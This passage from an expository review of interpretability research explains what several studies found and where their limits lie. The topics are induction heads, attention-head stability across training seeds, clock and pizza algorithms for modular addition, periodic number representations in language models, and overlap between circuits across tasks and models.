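The evidence from DNA models is behavioural. In *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners*, Breslow, Mishra and colleagues (2025) compared Evo2, a family of models trained mostly to predict the next letter of DNA sequences, with the Qwen3 language models. They wrote 100 rules that turn one string of eight bits into another, such as reversing the string or flipping its bits. They encoded the bits as two of the four DNA letters for Evo2 and as two digits for Qwen3. Each model received several examples of a rule and then a new string to transform.

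The Evo2 and Qwen3 families both became more accurate with more examples, by a similar amount each time the number doubled. Evo2 was best at copying and at local changes, while Qwen3 was better at rules that depend on a single bit or on a summary of the whole string, such as which bit is more common.

This doesn't show that Evo2 contains the induction circuit, because two models can improve at the same rate by different means. The string to transform never appeared among the examples, so solving the task in general takes more than a head that finds an exact match and copies what followed it. Breslow and colleagues cite separate work in which genomic models predict DNA by copying earlier parts of the sequence. That behaviour is closer to induction, but showing that the circuit is shared would still require tracing the components that produce the behaviour, as Pomerants and colleagues did for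 proteins.

### How stable heads are across seeds

The studies above searched for a known type of head and found it. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, asked how often any given head has a counterpart in another training run. They trained 26 configurations of GPT-style transformers, using 50 seeds for each configuration with two, four or eight layers and five seeds for each configuration with 12 layers.

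They compared heads by their attention patterns, which are directly comparable because they refer to positions in the text, not directions in the residual stream. For each head, they computed the cosine similarity between its pattern and that of each head in the same layer of another run, averaged it over 100 prompts, and kept the highest value. A head's stability is the average of these highest values over all the other runs.

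In one model with eight layers and eight heads per layer, average stability fell from about 1.0 in layer 1 to about 0.70 in layer 5. Other configurations also had their least stable heads in the middle layers, and the drop was larger in deeper models. Allowing matches between heads in different layers raised the scores only slightly, so the drop isn't mainly due to heads moving to a different layer.

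Attention weights are never negative, so two unrelated patterns usually have a similarity above zero, and choosing the best match of eight raises it further. These numbers therefore don't mean that 70% of the heads in layer 5 have a counterpart. Bali and colleagues also found that heads in the early and late layers resemble other heads in their own layer, and that heads in the middle layers are more distinctive. If most heads in a layer are alike, almost any of them will have a good match in another run. Part of the contrast between layers may therefore reflect how varied the heads are rather than how consistently training produces each one.

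Even so, the result counts against strong universality for attention heads, especially since unstable heads tended to be more important in deeper layers (though the correlations were small and noisy). It doesn't contradict the findings on induction heads. Bali and colleagues averaged over all heads and did not single out induction heads, which are a small minority in most models. An induction head could also be present in every run but get a low stability score, because its attention pattern depends on what it does when nothing in the text repeats. And the models with up to eight layers were trained on only 2 billion tokens, within the period when induction heads were still forming in Olsson and colleagues' small models. The timing differs between training set-ups, but some of these runs may have ended before the heads had fully formed.

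Stability also depends on the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training. Bali and colleagues trained each configuration with both Adam and AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks the weights slightly at each step. Heads in the deeper models were clearly more stable with AdamW, while the models' accuracy at predicting text hardly changed. Layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable, which fits this result. Some of the variation between seeds can therefore be avoided without changing the task or the architecture.

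Bali and colleagues found that the residual stream was considerably more stable than the heads that write to it. Different sets of heads may add up to similar hidden states. But they measured the residual stream with CKA and the heads with cosine similarity, so the size of the gap between the two scores has no clear meaning.

### A built-in copying head

If training produces induction heads because models need to copy, a model with another way to copy should develop fewer of them. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) provides a test of this, although Godey and Artzi mainly wanted to build better models. They note that in a widely used collection of web text, about 60% of tokens also appear among the roughly 4,000 tokens before them. A standard transformer can use attention to find the earlier occurrence, but it must then make its prediction through a final matrix that scores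 every token in the vocabulary.

Their models have an additional head at the output, which points at an earlier position and proposes the token there. The final prediction combines the two:

p(v) = (1 − λ) p_vocabulary(v) + λ p_copy(v)

Here p_copy(v) is the total attention the copying head gives to earlier occurrences of the token v. The model computes a new λ at each position. After "A B C A B", if the copying head gives C 90% of its attention and λ is 0.5, copying contributes 0.45 to the probability of C.

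Godey and Artzi counted induction heads in models with 1.7 billion parameters, using a threshold of 0.3 on sequences of 64 random tokens that occurred twice. The standard models had 13 to 15, while those with the copying head had 4, not counting the copying head itself. The copying-head models that used full attention, or a mixture of full and local attention, predicted the second half of a repeated sequence almost perfectly at every length tested, while the standard models got worse as the sequences grew longer.

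The simplest explanation for the drop in induction heads is that the added head does copying that standard models spread across many heads. Like an induction head, it compares a query with keys, so the lookup has moved to a different part of the network. A low count of induction heads in a new architecture would therefore not show that it lacks the operation, since another component may be doing the copying. The drop might also have other causes, because the copying head gives the training signal a second route back into the network and so changes how the rest of the model learns.

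## Arithmetic in small networks and number features in large ones, from 2023

An induction head is only a small part of a language model, but when a network does just one simple task, researchers can try to explain its whole computation and then compare complete algorithms between training runs. The task they have studied most is modular addition, where the answer is the remainder after dividing a + b by a fixed number p. Adding hours on a clock is modular addition with p = 12, so 9 + 5 = 2.

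### Adding by rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with nothing to indicate that 6 comes after 5. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It memorized the training pairs within about 1,400 passes through the data but performed poorly on the rest until around pass 10,000. Researchers call this delayed generalization grokking.

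The network had learned to add by rotating points around circles. It uses a few frequencies, which are whole numbers k, and for each one it places the number n on a circle at the angle wn, where w = 2πk/p. The embedding of n therefore contains cos(wn) and sin(wn). The attention and feed-forward layers combine the two inputs using the identities

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

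For every possible answer c, the last matrices multiply cos(w(a + b)) by cos(wc) and sin(w(a + b)) by sin(wc), then add the two products. The sum equals cos(w(a + b − c)), which is the score for c and is largest when c is the correct remainder.

On the clock face with k = 1, each hour is 30 degrees. To add 9 and 5, start with their positions: 9 is at 270 degrees, with coordinates (0, −1), and 5 is at 150 degrees, with coordinates (−0.87, 0.5). For the sum of the angles, the identities give a cosine of (0)(−0.87) − (−1)(0.5) = 0.5 and a sine of (−1)(−0.87) + (0)(0.5) = 0.87. These are the coordinates of 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock.

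With one frequency, the neighbouring answers 1 and 3 score almost as high as 2. Adding a second frequency, k = 5, separates them:

| Answer c | Score, k = 1 | Score, k = 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 0 or 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 5 or 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 or 10 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 7 or 9 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 8 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The network that Nanda and colleagues analyzed used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A weighted sum of five cosines, one for each frequency, explained 95% of the variation in its scores. Removing these frequencies from the scores made the predictions worse than chance, while removing all the others reduced the loss by 70%.

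Four more seeds learned the same method with different sets of frequencies: 2, 9, 19 and 31 in the first run; 40, 44 and 53 in the second; 31, 45, 49 and 52 in the third; and 17, 32, 42 and 51 in the fourth. Across all five runs, three frequencies occur twice, which is about what we would expect if each run drew its frequencies at random from the 56 available.

This is because the network receives the numbers as arbitrary symbols, and no frequency suits the task better than another. If we multiply every number by 3 modulo 113, all the sums remain correct, but a circle of frequency k in the new numbering has frequency 3k in the old one. The choice of frequency is therefore little more than a choice of labels, like the order of the neurons in a layer.

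### From addition to other groups

Chughtai and colleagues extended this algorithm to other groups. A group is a set of operations that we can carry out one after another, such as the 120 ways of reordering five objects. Given two reorderings a and b, the network must output the single reordering ab that has the same effect as carrying out both in turn.

In group theory, a representation ρ assigns a matrix to every element of the group so that ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). The proposed algorithm looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them to get ρ(ab), and scores each candidate answer c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹). When c is correct, this product is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. In modular addition, the matrices are rotations of the plane and the trace is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), so Nanda and colleagues' algorithm is a special case of this one.

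The researchers found evidence of this algorithm in transformers and in simpler feed-forward networks, across seven groups with four seeds each. The networks were much less consistent in which representations they learned. The researchers trained a feed-forward network on the reorderings of five objects with 50 different seeds. Most runs learned two representations, typically a one-dimensional one that records whether a reordering is even or odd and the four-dimensional standard representation. Some learned more, or learned five-dimensional ones, but none learned the six-dimensional one. The networks consistently learned the one-dimensional representation first, but did not learn the others strictly in order of size. Transformers learned fewer representations than the feed-forward networks, despite having more parameters.

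This variation is stronger evidence against strong universality than the changing frequencies, because renumbering the elements can't turn a one-dimensional representation into a four-dimensional one. But the selection is not completely arbitrary, since the standard representation appeared more often than another of the same size that, according to Chughtai and colleagues, performs better for the same total weight.

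How ReLU neurons multiply two matrices is the least certain part of the account. In the network the researchers studied most closely, the product ρ(ab) accounted for only 11% of the variation in the neurons for the standard representation. Removing it raised the loss from almost zero to 7.55, so the network needs it, but this doesn't show how the neurons compute it. In 2024 Dashiell Stander and colleagues reverse-engineered networks trained on permutations and found circuits built on cosets. On the clock face, the hours 2, 5, 8 and 11 form a coset because they all leave remainder 2 when divided by 3. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, take the coset circuits to refute the claim that all these networks use the representation algorithm. The two accounts might still be compatible if individual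 neurons respond to cosets and their sum gives ρ(ab).

Multiplication modulo a prime is also a group operation once we leave out zero. Earlier analyses found that networks trained on it used nearly every frequency, which suggested a different, less interpretable algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces this result to the analyses' choice of frequencies. Modulo 7, every number except zero is a power of 3. Since 2 = 3² and 4 = 3⁴, adding the exponents gives 2 × 4 = 3⁶ = 1. A one-layer transformer trained on multiplication modulo 113 multiplies in a similar way. When the numbers are ordered by their exponents, its embeddings have only a few frequencies, and the network adds the exponents as before. An analysis can therefore miss a shared algorithm if it puts the inputs in the wrong order.

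### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, reported that a small change in architecture leads to a different algorithm. They call the method described above the "clock". It needs products such as cos(wa)cos(wb), which a transformer can get from attention, which multiplies values by weights that depend on the input. When Zhong and colleagues held the attention weights constant, networks still learned to add modulo 59, and many still placed the numbers on circles. But the networks used a method that needs only absolute values, which ReLU neurons can supply because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

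This method, called the pizza, first averages the two points. For 9 + 5 on the clock face, the average of (0, −1) and (−0.87, 0.5) is (−0.43, −0.25), which lies at 210 degrees. For 1 + 1, the average lies at 30 degrees. All pairs with the same sum have averages on one line through the centre, so the network only has to identify the line.

Doubling the angle does this, since 420 degrees and 60 degrees both point to 2 o'clock. The network can approximate the doubling because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. In a simple version, the point (x, y) becomes

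(|x| − |y|, (|x + y| − |x − y|)/√2)

For 9 + 5, this gives (0.18, 0.35), which lies at 63 degrees and is closest to the answer 2.

The pizza fails when the two numbers are opposite each other. The averages of 8 and 2 and of 9 and 3 both lie at the centre, although the sums are 10 and 0. The score for an answer therefore has an extra factor that shrinks as the points move apart:

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

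Using several circles reduces the problem, because numbers that are opposite on one circle may be close on another. One pizza network was 33% accurate when Zhong and colleagues kept only one of its circles and 91% accurate when they kept three.

The researchers distinguished the pizza and clock algorithms by how the scores behave. In a network that uses the pizza algorithm, small changes to the embeddings of a and b affect a score in the same way, because the network adds the embeddings first. The similarity of these effects was 99% in a typical network with constant attention, compared with 33% in one with ordinary attention. The score of the correct answer also depended strongly on a − b in the first network and much less in the second. As the researchers moved gradually from constant to ordinary attention, the networks switched from pizza to clock at a fairly definite point, and wider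 networks switched closer to ordinary attention.

This looked like a counterexample to universality, because networks with almost the same architecture, trained on the same task, reached perfect accuracy by two different calculations. Many other networks used neither. By a strict criterion, only 34% of the one-layer transformers had circular embeddings, and 6% to 12% of the deeper ones did. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left these arrangements for later study.

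### Are they one algorithm?

McCracken and colleagues argue that both methods are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders. If an hour on a 12-hour clock leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3, it is 2, 5, 8 or 11. If it also leaves remainder 2 when divided by 4, it must be 2.

A prime such as 59 cannot be split into smaller factors, so the networks use an approximate version. Each neuron responds to a set of answers that lie close together on the circle for its frequency, and the correct answer is the one these sets share across frequencies. McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of frequencies needed to give the correct answer a clear lead grows only with the logarithm of p. For p = 113, their bound implies that four randomly chosen frequencies give the correct answer a lead of more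 than 0.4 at least half the time, on a scale where each frequency adds at most 1. Nanda and colleagues' networks used three to five frequencies.

The number of learned frequencies also grew roughly logarithmically in clocks, pizzas and feed-forward networks. An exception is a feed-forward network with one hidden layer and no learned embeddings, which learns all the frequencies.

In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), the same group made a more direct comparison. They collected all the first-layer neurons that share a frequency and studied the shape of their joint activity before ReLU. Each neuron's input is close to

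cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ)

where φ and ψ are constants that the neuron learns. If φ and ψ are equal in every neuron, the joint activity depends only on the sum of the two points on the circle, and the possible sums fill a disc. This is the pizza's average, doubled. If φ and ψ vary independently, the joint activity traces a torus, the surface of a doughnut, with one circle for a and another for b. Adding the coordinates of the two circles turns the torus into the disc, so the disc is a linear projection of the torus. A pure clock, whose points lie only on a single circle, is impossible under these conditions.

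The networks that Zhong and colleagues had published as examples of the clock and the pizza both had the disc. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues then trained hundreds of networks and recorded which pair of inputs each neuron responded to most. Networks with constant attention and those with ordinary attention gave nearly the same results. Feed-forward networks that received the two embeddings side by side had the torus instead.

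The two groups of researchers define sameness differently. Zhong and colleagues compare the steps of a calculation and the pattern of its scores. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compare the shapes of hidden states, and put two shapes in the same class if a linear projection turns one into the other. The second standard is loose because a projection can discard information that matters. For example, the disc merges the pairs (8, 2) and (9, 3) at its centre, while the torus keeps them apart.

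Part of the agreement also follows from the design. Without learned attention, the first feed-forward layer receives a linear function of the two embeddings, so if the embeddings form circles, that input must be a projection of the torus. The finding about ordinary attention is more informative because attention could have multiplied the two inputs but mostly did not.

The two kinds of attention still produce somewhat different networks. A few neurons in the networks with ordinary attention respond to cos(w(a + b)), as a clock requires. Changing the two embeddings also has clearly different effects on average in the two kinds of network, although individual networks overlap. On a measure of distance between distributions, where 0 means identical, the two kinds are 0.78 apart in these effects but only 0.03 apart in which inputs their neurons prefer. The evidence therefore removes the sharp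 division between clock and pizza, but the networks still differ in how much they multiply. It also applies only to networks whose neurons each follow one frequency, which may exclude some of Zhong and colleagues' non-circular networks.

### Periods in language models' numbers

Language models also have periodic number representations, although most of their training text is not arithmetic. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, studied the embeddings of the numbers from 0 to 999. If e(n) is the embedding of n and N is how many numbers there are, the Fourier transform

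F_ν = (1/√N) Σₙ e(n) e^(−2πiνn)

measures how strongly the embeddings follow a wave of frequency ν, whose period is 1/ν. A large value at ν = 1/10 means that some property of the embeddings tends to repeat every ten numbers.

The researchers found spikes at the periods 2, 5 and 10 in every pretrained system they examined, including transformers such as Llama-3 and DeepSeek-V3, state-space models such as Mamba, and older word embeddings such as GloVe. But the same spikes appeared when they replaced each number's embedding with its frequency in the training text. If multiples of 5 and 10 are more common than their neighbours, any system that records how common a number is will have these spikes. Shared spikes alone are therefore weak evidence of a shared understanding of numbers.

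A more demanding test is whether a simple linear classifier can find n modulo T, such as the last digit when T is 10, from the embedding of n. Fu and colleagues score it by κ, which corrects the accuracy for guessing:

κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T)

Fu and colleagues trained three language models of roughly 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens. They multiply κ by 100, so chance is 0 and perfect classification is 100. For the last digit, a transformer scored 85, or about 87% accuracy. Gated DeltaNet, a linear recurrent network that writes to its memory with a form of the delta rule, scored 78. An LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, stayed at chance even though its spike at period 10 was larger than the transformer's. Fu and colleagues call the shared spikes spectral convergence and the linearly readable classes geometric convergence.

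### Why a spike is not enough

To explain the LSTM's result, they proved a theorem about what a spike measures. Sort the numbers into T classes by their remainder, and let μ_r be the average embedding of class r and μ the average of all the embeddings. If Φ_T is the total Fourier power at the frequencies 1/T, 2/T, ..., (T − 1)/T, then

Φ_T / N = (1/T) Σᵣ ‖μ_r − μ‖²

The power at period T thus depends only on how far apart the class averages are. If the embeddings vary widely within each class, the classes can still overlap completely.

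According to the first of the theorem's two parts, no linear probe does better than chance if Φ_T is zero. This is true of logistic regression, the probe Fu and colleagues use, because its best fit then ignores the embedding. Other linear classifiers can do better. Suppose three even numbers have the one-dimensional embeddings −1, −1 and 2, and three odd numbers have 1, 1 and −2. Both averages are 0, but the rule "positive means odd" is right for four of the six numbers.

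The second part states that Φ_T can be as large as we like while every linear classifier stays arbitrarily close to chance. The proof gives each number a one-dimensional embedding. It writes n as r + mT, where r is the remainder and m counts the complete blocks of T before n, and sets

e(n) = Ar + Bm

For T = 10 and A = 5, the number 37 has the embedding 35 + 3B. If B is 0.03, every number ending in 7 lies between 35 and 38, while those ending in 8 start at 40, so a linear classifier can separate all ten classes. If B is 50, the embeddings of 37, 38 and 47 are 185, 190 and 235, and the last digits cycle from 0 to 9 along the line. A linear classifier can cut the line into at most ten intervals, one per class, so it can classify at most 10.9% of the numbers correctly. Φ₁₀ is the same in both cases because changing B shifts all the class averages by the same amount.

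With many dimensions, the relevant measure is the highest ratio of between-class to within-class variation along any single direction. This ratio was about 100 times smaller in the LSTM than in the transformer.

Fu and colleagues count Nanda and colleagues among those who inferred modular structure from Fourier spectra. Their criticism is weaker in this case because Nanda and colleagues also removed the frequencies and observed that the network failed.

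### What the training text contributes

Fu and colleagues altered the training data or the context available to the transformer to find out where the readable classes come from. The spikes hardly changed in any version, but the readability of the last digit did change.

| Change to the training | κ for the last digit |
|---|---|
| None | 85 |
| At most eight numbers in view of one another | 77 |
| At most two numbers in view of each other | 53 |
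| No number in view of another | 45 |
| Context limited to 64 tokens | 72 |
| Context limited to two tokens | 41 |
| Numbers replaced by a sequence of numbers from other texts | 29 |
| Every number redrawn at random, keeping overall frequencies | Chance |

The last row shows that frequencies alone produce the spikes but not the readable classes. For those, the model needs information about which words and numbers occur together. Surrounding words provide some of this information, since the model still scores 45 when it cannot relate numbers to each other. Sequences of numbers also provide some, since the score stays above chance when the numbers keep a natural order but are separated from their original text. Neither source alone accounts for the full result.

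### Architecture, optimizer and size

The LSTM's failure seems to come largely from its lack of residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. With these connections, its score rose from chance to 39 for the last digit and 85 for odd versus even, so recurrence alone does not explain the failure. Reducing the LSTM from 12 layers to four made no difference. The LSTM had only about half as many parameters as the transformer outside its embeddings, so the comparison between the two is not perfectly controlled, but adding residual connections directly tests one design choice.

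The optimizer also matters, though not in a consistent direction. The table compares AdamW with Muon, a newer optimizer, on the last-digit test:

| Model | κ with Muon | κ with AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85 | 72 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 78 | 70 |
| Mamba-2 | 77 | 80 |

Larger pretrained models agree much more closely. In eight models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters, including transformers and state-space models, κ was at least 98 for periods 2, 5 and 10. Results for other periods varied by model. For remainders after division by 3, GPT-2 was at chance, while Llama-3-8B and Mamba-2.8B scored above 99. Only DeepSeek-V3, the largest, did well on remainders after division by 7, with a score of 84. A number's final digits don't determine its remainder after division by 3 or 7, so the larger models seem to have learned more about numbers than which digits they end in.

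A successful probe doesn't show that a model uses the information. Fu and colleagues trained two of their transformers further on addition, and the one whose classes a probe could read learned faster than the one whose earlier training numbers they had redrawn at random. But redrawing the numbers also removed everything else that text can teach about individual numbers, so the difference might have other causes.

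### Learning numbers from addition alone

When the researchers trained transformers only on addition, the results depended on how the tokenizer split numbers. When long numbers were split into three-digit chunks, the classes for 2, 5 and 10 were almost perfectly readable with both optimizers. When the sums were small enough for every number to be a single token, the classes could be read only at near-chance accuracy, and the spectrum varied with the optimizer and seed. Under AdamW, only one of the two seeds produced a model that generalized to new sums.

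Fu and colleagues attribute this to the subproblems that chunks create. To add 704,512 and 403,600, a model has to add the last chunks, 512 and 600, and output 112 with a carry. It must therefore add modulo 1,000, which is divisible by 2, 5 and 10. A sum of single tokens below 1,000 never wraps around, so the task does not favour modular structure. In a test on six-digit addition, the periods appeared with three-digit chunks but not when most numbers were single tokens, which supports this explanation.

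The periods also depend on the number base. Models that added in base 15 learned remainders for 3, 5 and 15 instead of 2, 5 and 10, and models that added in base 16 learned none. Fu and colleagues point out that 10 and 15 are products of different primes, which lets a model split the problem into independent parts, while 16 is a power of 2. Chunked addition in base 16 still wraps around at a multiple of 2, so if wrapping around were enough to produce readable remainders, the base-16 model should at least have learned to tell odd numbers from even ones.

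## Circuits reused across tasks and model families, from 2023

Most of what a language model does is more complicated than addition, and nobody can write out the whole computation. Researchers instead look for the circuit behind a particular task, then compare circuits across tasks and models.

### Finding and comparing circuits

The search for a circuit usually starts with two prompts that differ in one detail. After "Anna and Tom went to the shop. Tom gave the bag to", a model should continue with "Anna". If "Anna" replaces the second "Tom", it should continue with "Tom". The experimenter copies each component's output from the second run into the first, one at a time, and measures how much the model's preference for "Anna" falls.

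Patching every component in a separate run is slow in a large model, so attribution methods estimate all the effects at once. They multiply the difference in a component's activation between the two prompts by the gradient, which is the rate at which the answer's score changes with that activation. The estimate can be wrong if the gradient is taken at a single point. Suppose an activation is 2 on the first prompt and 0 on the second, and the score is its square. Patching lowers the score by 4, but the gradient at 2 is 4, so the estimate is 8. A method called EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts. If the activation moves evenly from 2 to 0, the average gradient is 2 and the estimate is 4, which matches the true effect. ACDC, a slower method, tests connections by removing them one at a time and keeps those whose removal changes the output by more than a threshold.

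The usual measure of overlap between two circuits A and B is the Jaccard index:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If two circuits of ten components share six, they contain 14 different components in total, so the index is 6/14, or 0.43. In a model with 100 components, two random circuits of ten share one component on average, which gives an index of about 0.05.

Researchers can also test one task's circuit on another task. They either keep only that circuit and check whether the model can still do the second task, or remove it and measure how much worse the model does.

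### Names and colours in GPT-2

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compares two tasks in GPT-2 Medium. The first is indirect object identification (IOI), the task with names described above. In the second, Colored Objects, the prompt lists three objects with their colours, such as a green pen, a red cup and a black hat, and asks for the colour of one of them. Both tasks require the model to copy one of several candidate words from the prompt.

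In IOI, duplicate-token heads and induction heads detect that "Tom" has occurred before. Inhibition heads in later layers pass this information to mover heads, which then attend less to "Tom". The mover heads copy the name they attend to, so they copy "Anna". A negative mover head also lowers the score of "Tom" directly. Kevin Wang and colleagues first described this circuit in GPT-2 Small in 2022, and Merullo and colleagues found all its components in the larger model.

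In Colored Objects, the early heads detect that the object in the question has occurred before, and the mover heads copy a colour. Content gatherer heads replace the inhibition heads. They bring information about the object to the end of the prompt, which steers the mover heads toward what to copy instead of away from what to avoid. When the researchers stopped these heads from attending to the question, accuracy fell from about 50% to 35%, about chance for three colours. Doing the same to random heads in the same layers left accuracy at about 50%.

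GPT-2 Medium's circuits for indirect object identification (IOI) and Colored Objects share 25 attention heads. Another four heads belong only to the IOI circuit and three only to the Colored Objects circuit, so the Jaccard index is 25/32, or 0.78. Two random sets of the same sizes, drawn from the model's 384 heads, would share about two. Circuits in the same model do not always overlap this much, and Merullo and colleagues note that the circuit GPT-2 Small uses to pick a larger number shares essentially no heads with its IOI circuit.

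GPT-2 Medium always answered with one of the three colours, but it was right only 49.6% of the time. The inhibition heads were active, but they attended to all the colours instead of only the wrong ones. Merullo and colleagues forced three inhibition heads and the negative mover head to attend to the two wrong colours. This raised accuracy to 93.7% without making any correct answer wrong. Changing only the inhibition heads raised accuracy to 81.5%, and changing only the negative mover head raised it to 78.1%.

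The researchers used their knowledge of which colours were wrong to direct the heads, so the higher accuracy doesn't show that the model could have solved the task unaided. One head also lowers the score of whatever it attends to, so directing it to the wrong colours was bound to raise accuracy. The effect of the inhibition heads is better evidence of reuse. After the change, the mover heads attended less to the wrong colours, as expected from the IOI circuit, and their contribution to the answer roughly tripled. The connection between inhibition heads and mover heads therefore works the same way for colours as for names, even though the model doesn't use it well for colours.

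### Components that every task needs

Other researchers have since reported overlapping circuits for continuing different kinds of sequence, such as numerals and months, and for different ways of editing strings. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) object that these studies don't distinguish components that carry out a shared algorithm from components that every task needs.

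To separate the two, they compared six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about colours, and an easy and a hard set of science questions. They used five models with two to four billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the 10% of components with the highest attribution scores, counting each attention head and each whole feed-forward layer as one component. A task's circuit consists of the components selected for at least half of its examples. They then repeated the analysis with individual feed-forward neurons in place of whole layers, and ran both versions with two attribution methods, EAP-IG and RelP.

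Their specificity test compares how much accuracy on a task drops when its own circuit is removed with the average drop when other tasks' circuits are removed. If removing the addition circuit lowers addition accuracy by 60 points, and removing the other five tasks' circuits lowers it by 55 on average, the specificity gap is 5 points.

| Measure | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
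|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of one example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit (median) | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap, in points | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

At the level of components, a model uses much the same circuit for every example of a task, but removing that circuit hurts other tasks almost as much as the task itself. With EAP-IG, the circuits for two different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56. The circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task had an index of only 0.23, so the choice of method affected the result more than the choice of task. Removing a circuit still usually did more damage than removing a random set with the same number of heads and feed-forward layers, so the circuits do contain important parts.

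Much of the overlap probably occurs because the units are large. A feed-forward layer has thousands of neurons, and two tasks can use different neurons in the same layer. EAP-IG also mostly selects these layers, which made up 93.5% and 98.5% of the circuits in the two Gemma models. Gemma-2-2B has 208 heads and 26 feed-forward layers, so the top 10% is 23 components. If two circuits each contain 22 feed-forward layers and one head, they must share at least 18 layers, and their Jaccard index is at least 0.64 whatever the tasks are.

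This can't explain the overlap that Merullo and colleagues found, because their circuits contain only attention heads. In Llama-3.2-3B, Li and Subramani found 17 components shared by all six tasks, of which 14 were feed-forward layers and three were attention heads. One head attends mostly to the start of the text, while the other two attend to the relevant words in every task. Those two are plausible shared primitives, although Li and Subramani call this evidence preliminary and did not analyze the feed-forward layers.

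Single neurons are specific to a task, but few of them recur from one example to the next, perhaps because different numbers or facts activate different neurons. Removing the neuron circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) didn't affect performance on IOI, so using neurons as the unit of comparison doesn't solve the problem of units. At the component level, addition shows the clearest evidence of a separate circuit. Removing the components in addition's circuit that were not in another task's circuit eliminated 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

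Li and Subramani accept that the overlap might reflect general operations that training favours because many tasks can use them. Testing this would require checking what a shared component does in each task, as Merullo and colleagues did for the mover heads.

### Different connections, same computation

Low overlap between circuits can also mislead. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) kept the task fixed and changed only how common the words in the prompt were. Each prompt contains five words, a target word, ten unrelated words, and then the first five again. The model has to continue with the target, which is the kind of copying that induction heads do. They tested four bands of word frequency and a mixed condition in five Pythia models, running ACDC three times per condition in each model with new prompts each time. This gave 75 circuits, each a set of connections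 between components.

In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, the average Jaccard index was 0.385 for two circuits from the same frequency band and 0.366 for two from different bands, so most of the disagreement between circuits arises even when the words are equally common. In the smallest model, the figures were 0.795 and 0.763. The difference between same-band and different-band pairs is small but statistically significant in all five models, and it could be evidence that the models process rare and common words differently.

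To test this, the researchers started with the connections that appeared in every condition and added those found for only one frequency band. Suppose the shared connections alone give 40% accuracy, and adding those found only for rare words raises it to 80% on rare words and 78% on other words. The gain on other words is then 38/40, or 95%, of the gain on rare words. The measured ratio ranged from 81% in the smallest model to 97% in the largest, so the connections that seemed specific to rare words helped almost as much with common ones. In the four larger models, the connections shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

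Makou and colleagues also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or answer from a memorized table, depending on a cue in the prompt. In six models, ablation showed that copying and answering from the table relied on different groups of components. The same circuit analysis then found differences in both structure and function.

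Two circuits for the same task may differ because the model has several interchangeable routes and the search kept different ones. This could also partly explain the low agreement between EAP-IG and RelP. Makou and colleagues did not look for differences between individual features or positions in the text, where the model might still treat rare and common words differently.

They also found that the testing method can make a circuit seem more complete than it is. Accuracy can be up to 85 percentage points higher when researchers keep all the outgoing connections of every component in the circuit, instead of only the selected ones. Most studies of reuse compare whole components, so they give little evidence of whether the connections are shared.

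### Do GPT-2 and Pythia use the same algorithm?

Researchers can't compute a Jaccard index for two different models, because a head in one has no predetermined counterpart in the other. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) test whether two models use the same algorithm for a task, which they call interpretive equivalence, without having to describe that algorithm.

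They first create variants of each model by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave the algorithm intact. They then ask whether a model's hidden states are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other model, measuring distance by how well a linear map converts one set into the other. If the two models use the same algorithm, each answer should be about equally common. Each round makes this comparison once for each model. If the model's own variant is closer in s comparisons over n rounds, the score is

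C = 1 − |s/n − 1|

In ten rounds there are 20 comparisons. If the model's own variant is closer in 19 of them, s/n is 1.9 and the score is 0.1. If it is closer in 11, the score is 0.9.

Sun and Toneva tried this on six handwritten algorithms for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10. They made 100 networks for each algorithm, with different architectures and weights. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high. Pairs with different algorithms that both sorted the list averaged 0.43, and pairs in which one sorted and the other looked for duplicates averaged 0.01. The score therefore seems to reflect how closely related two algorithms are.

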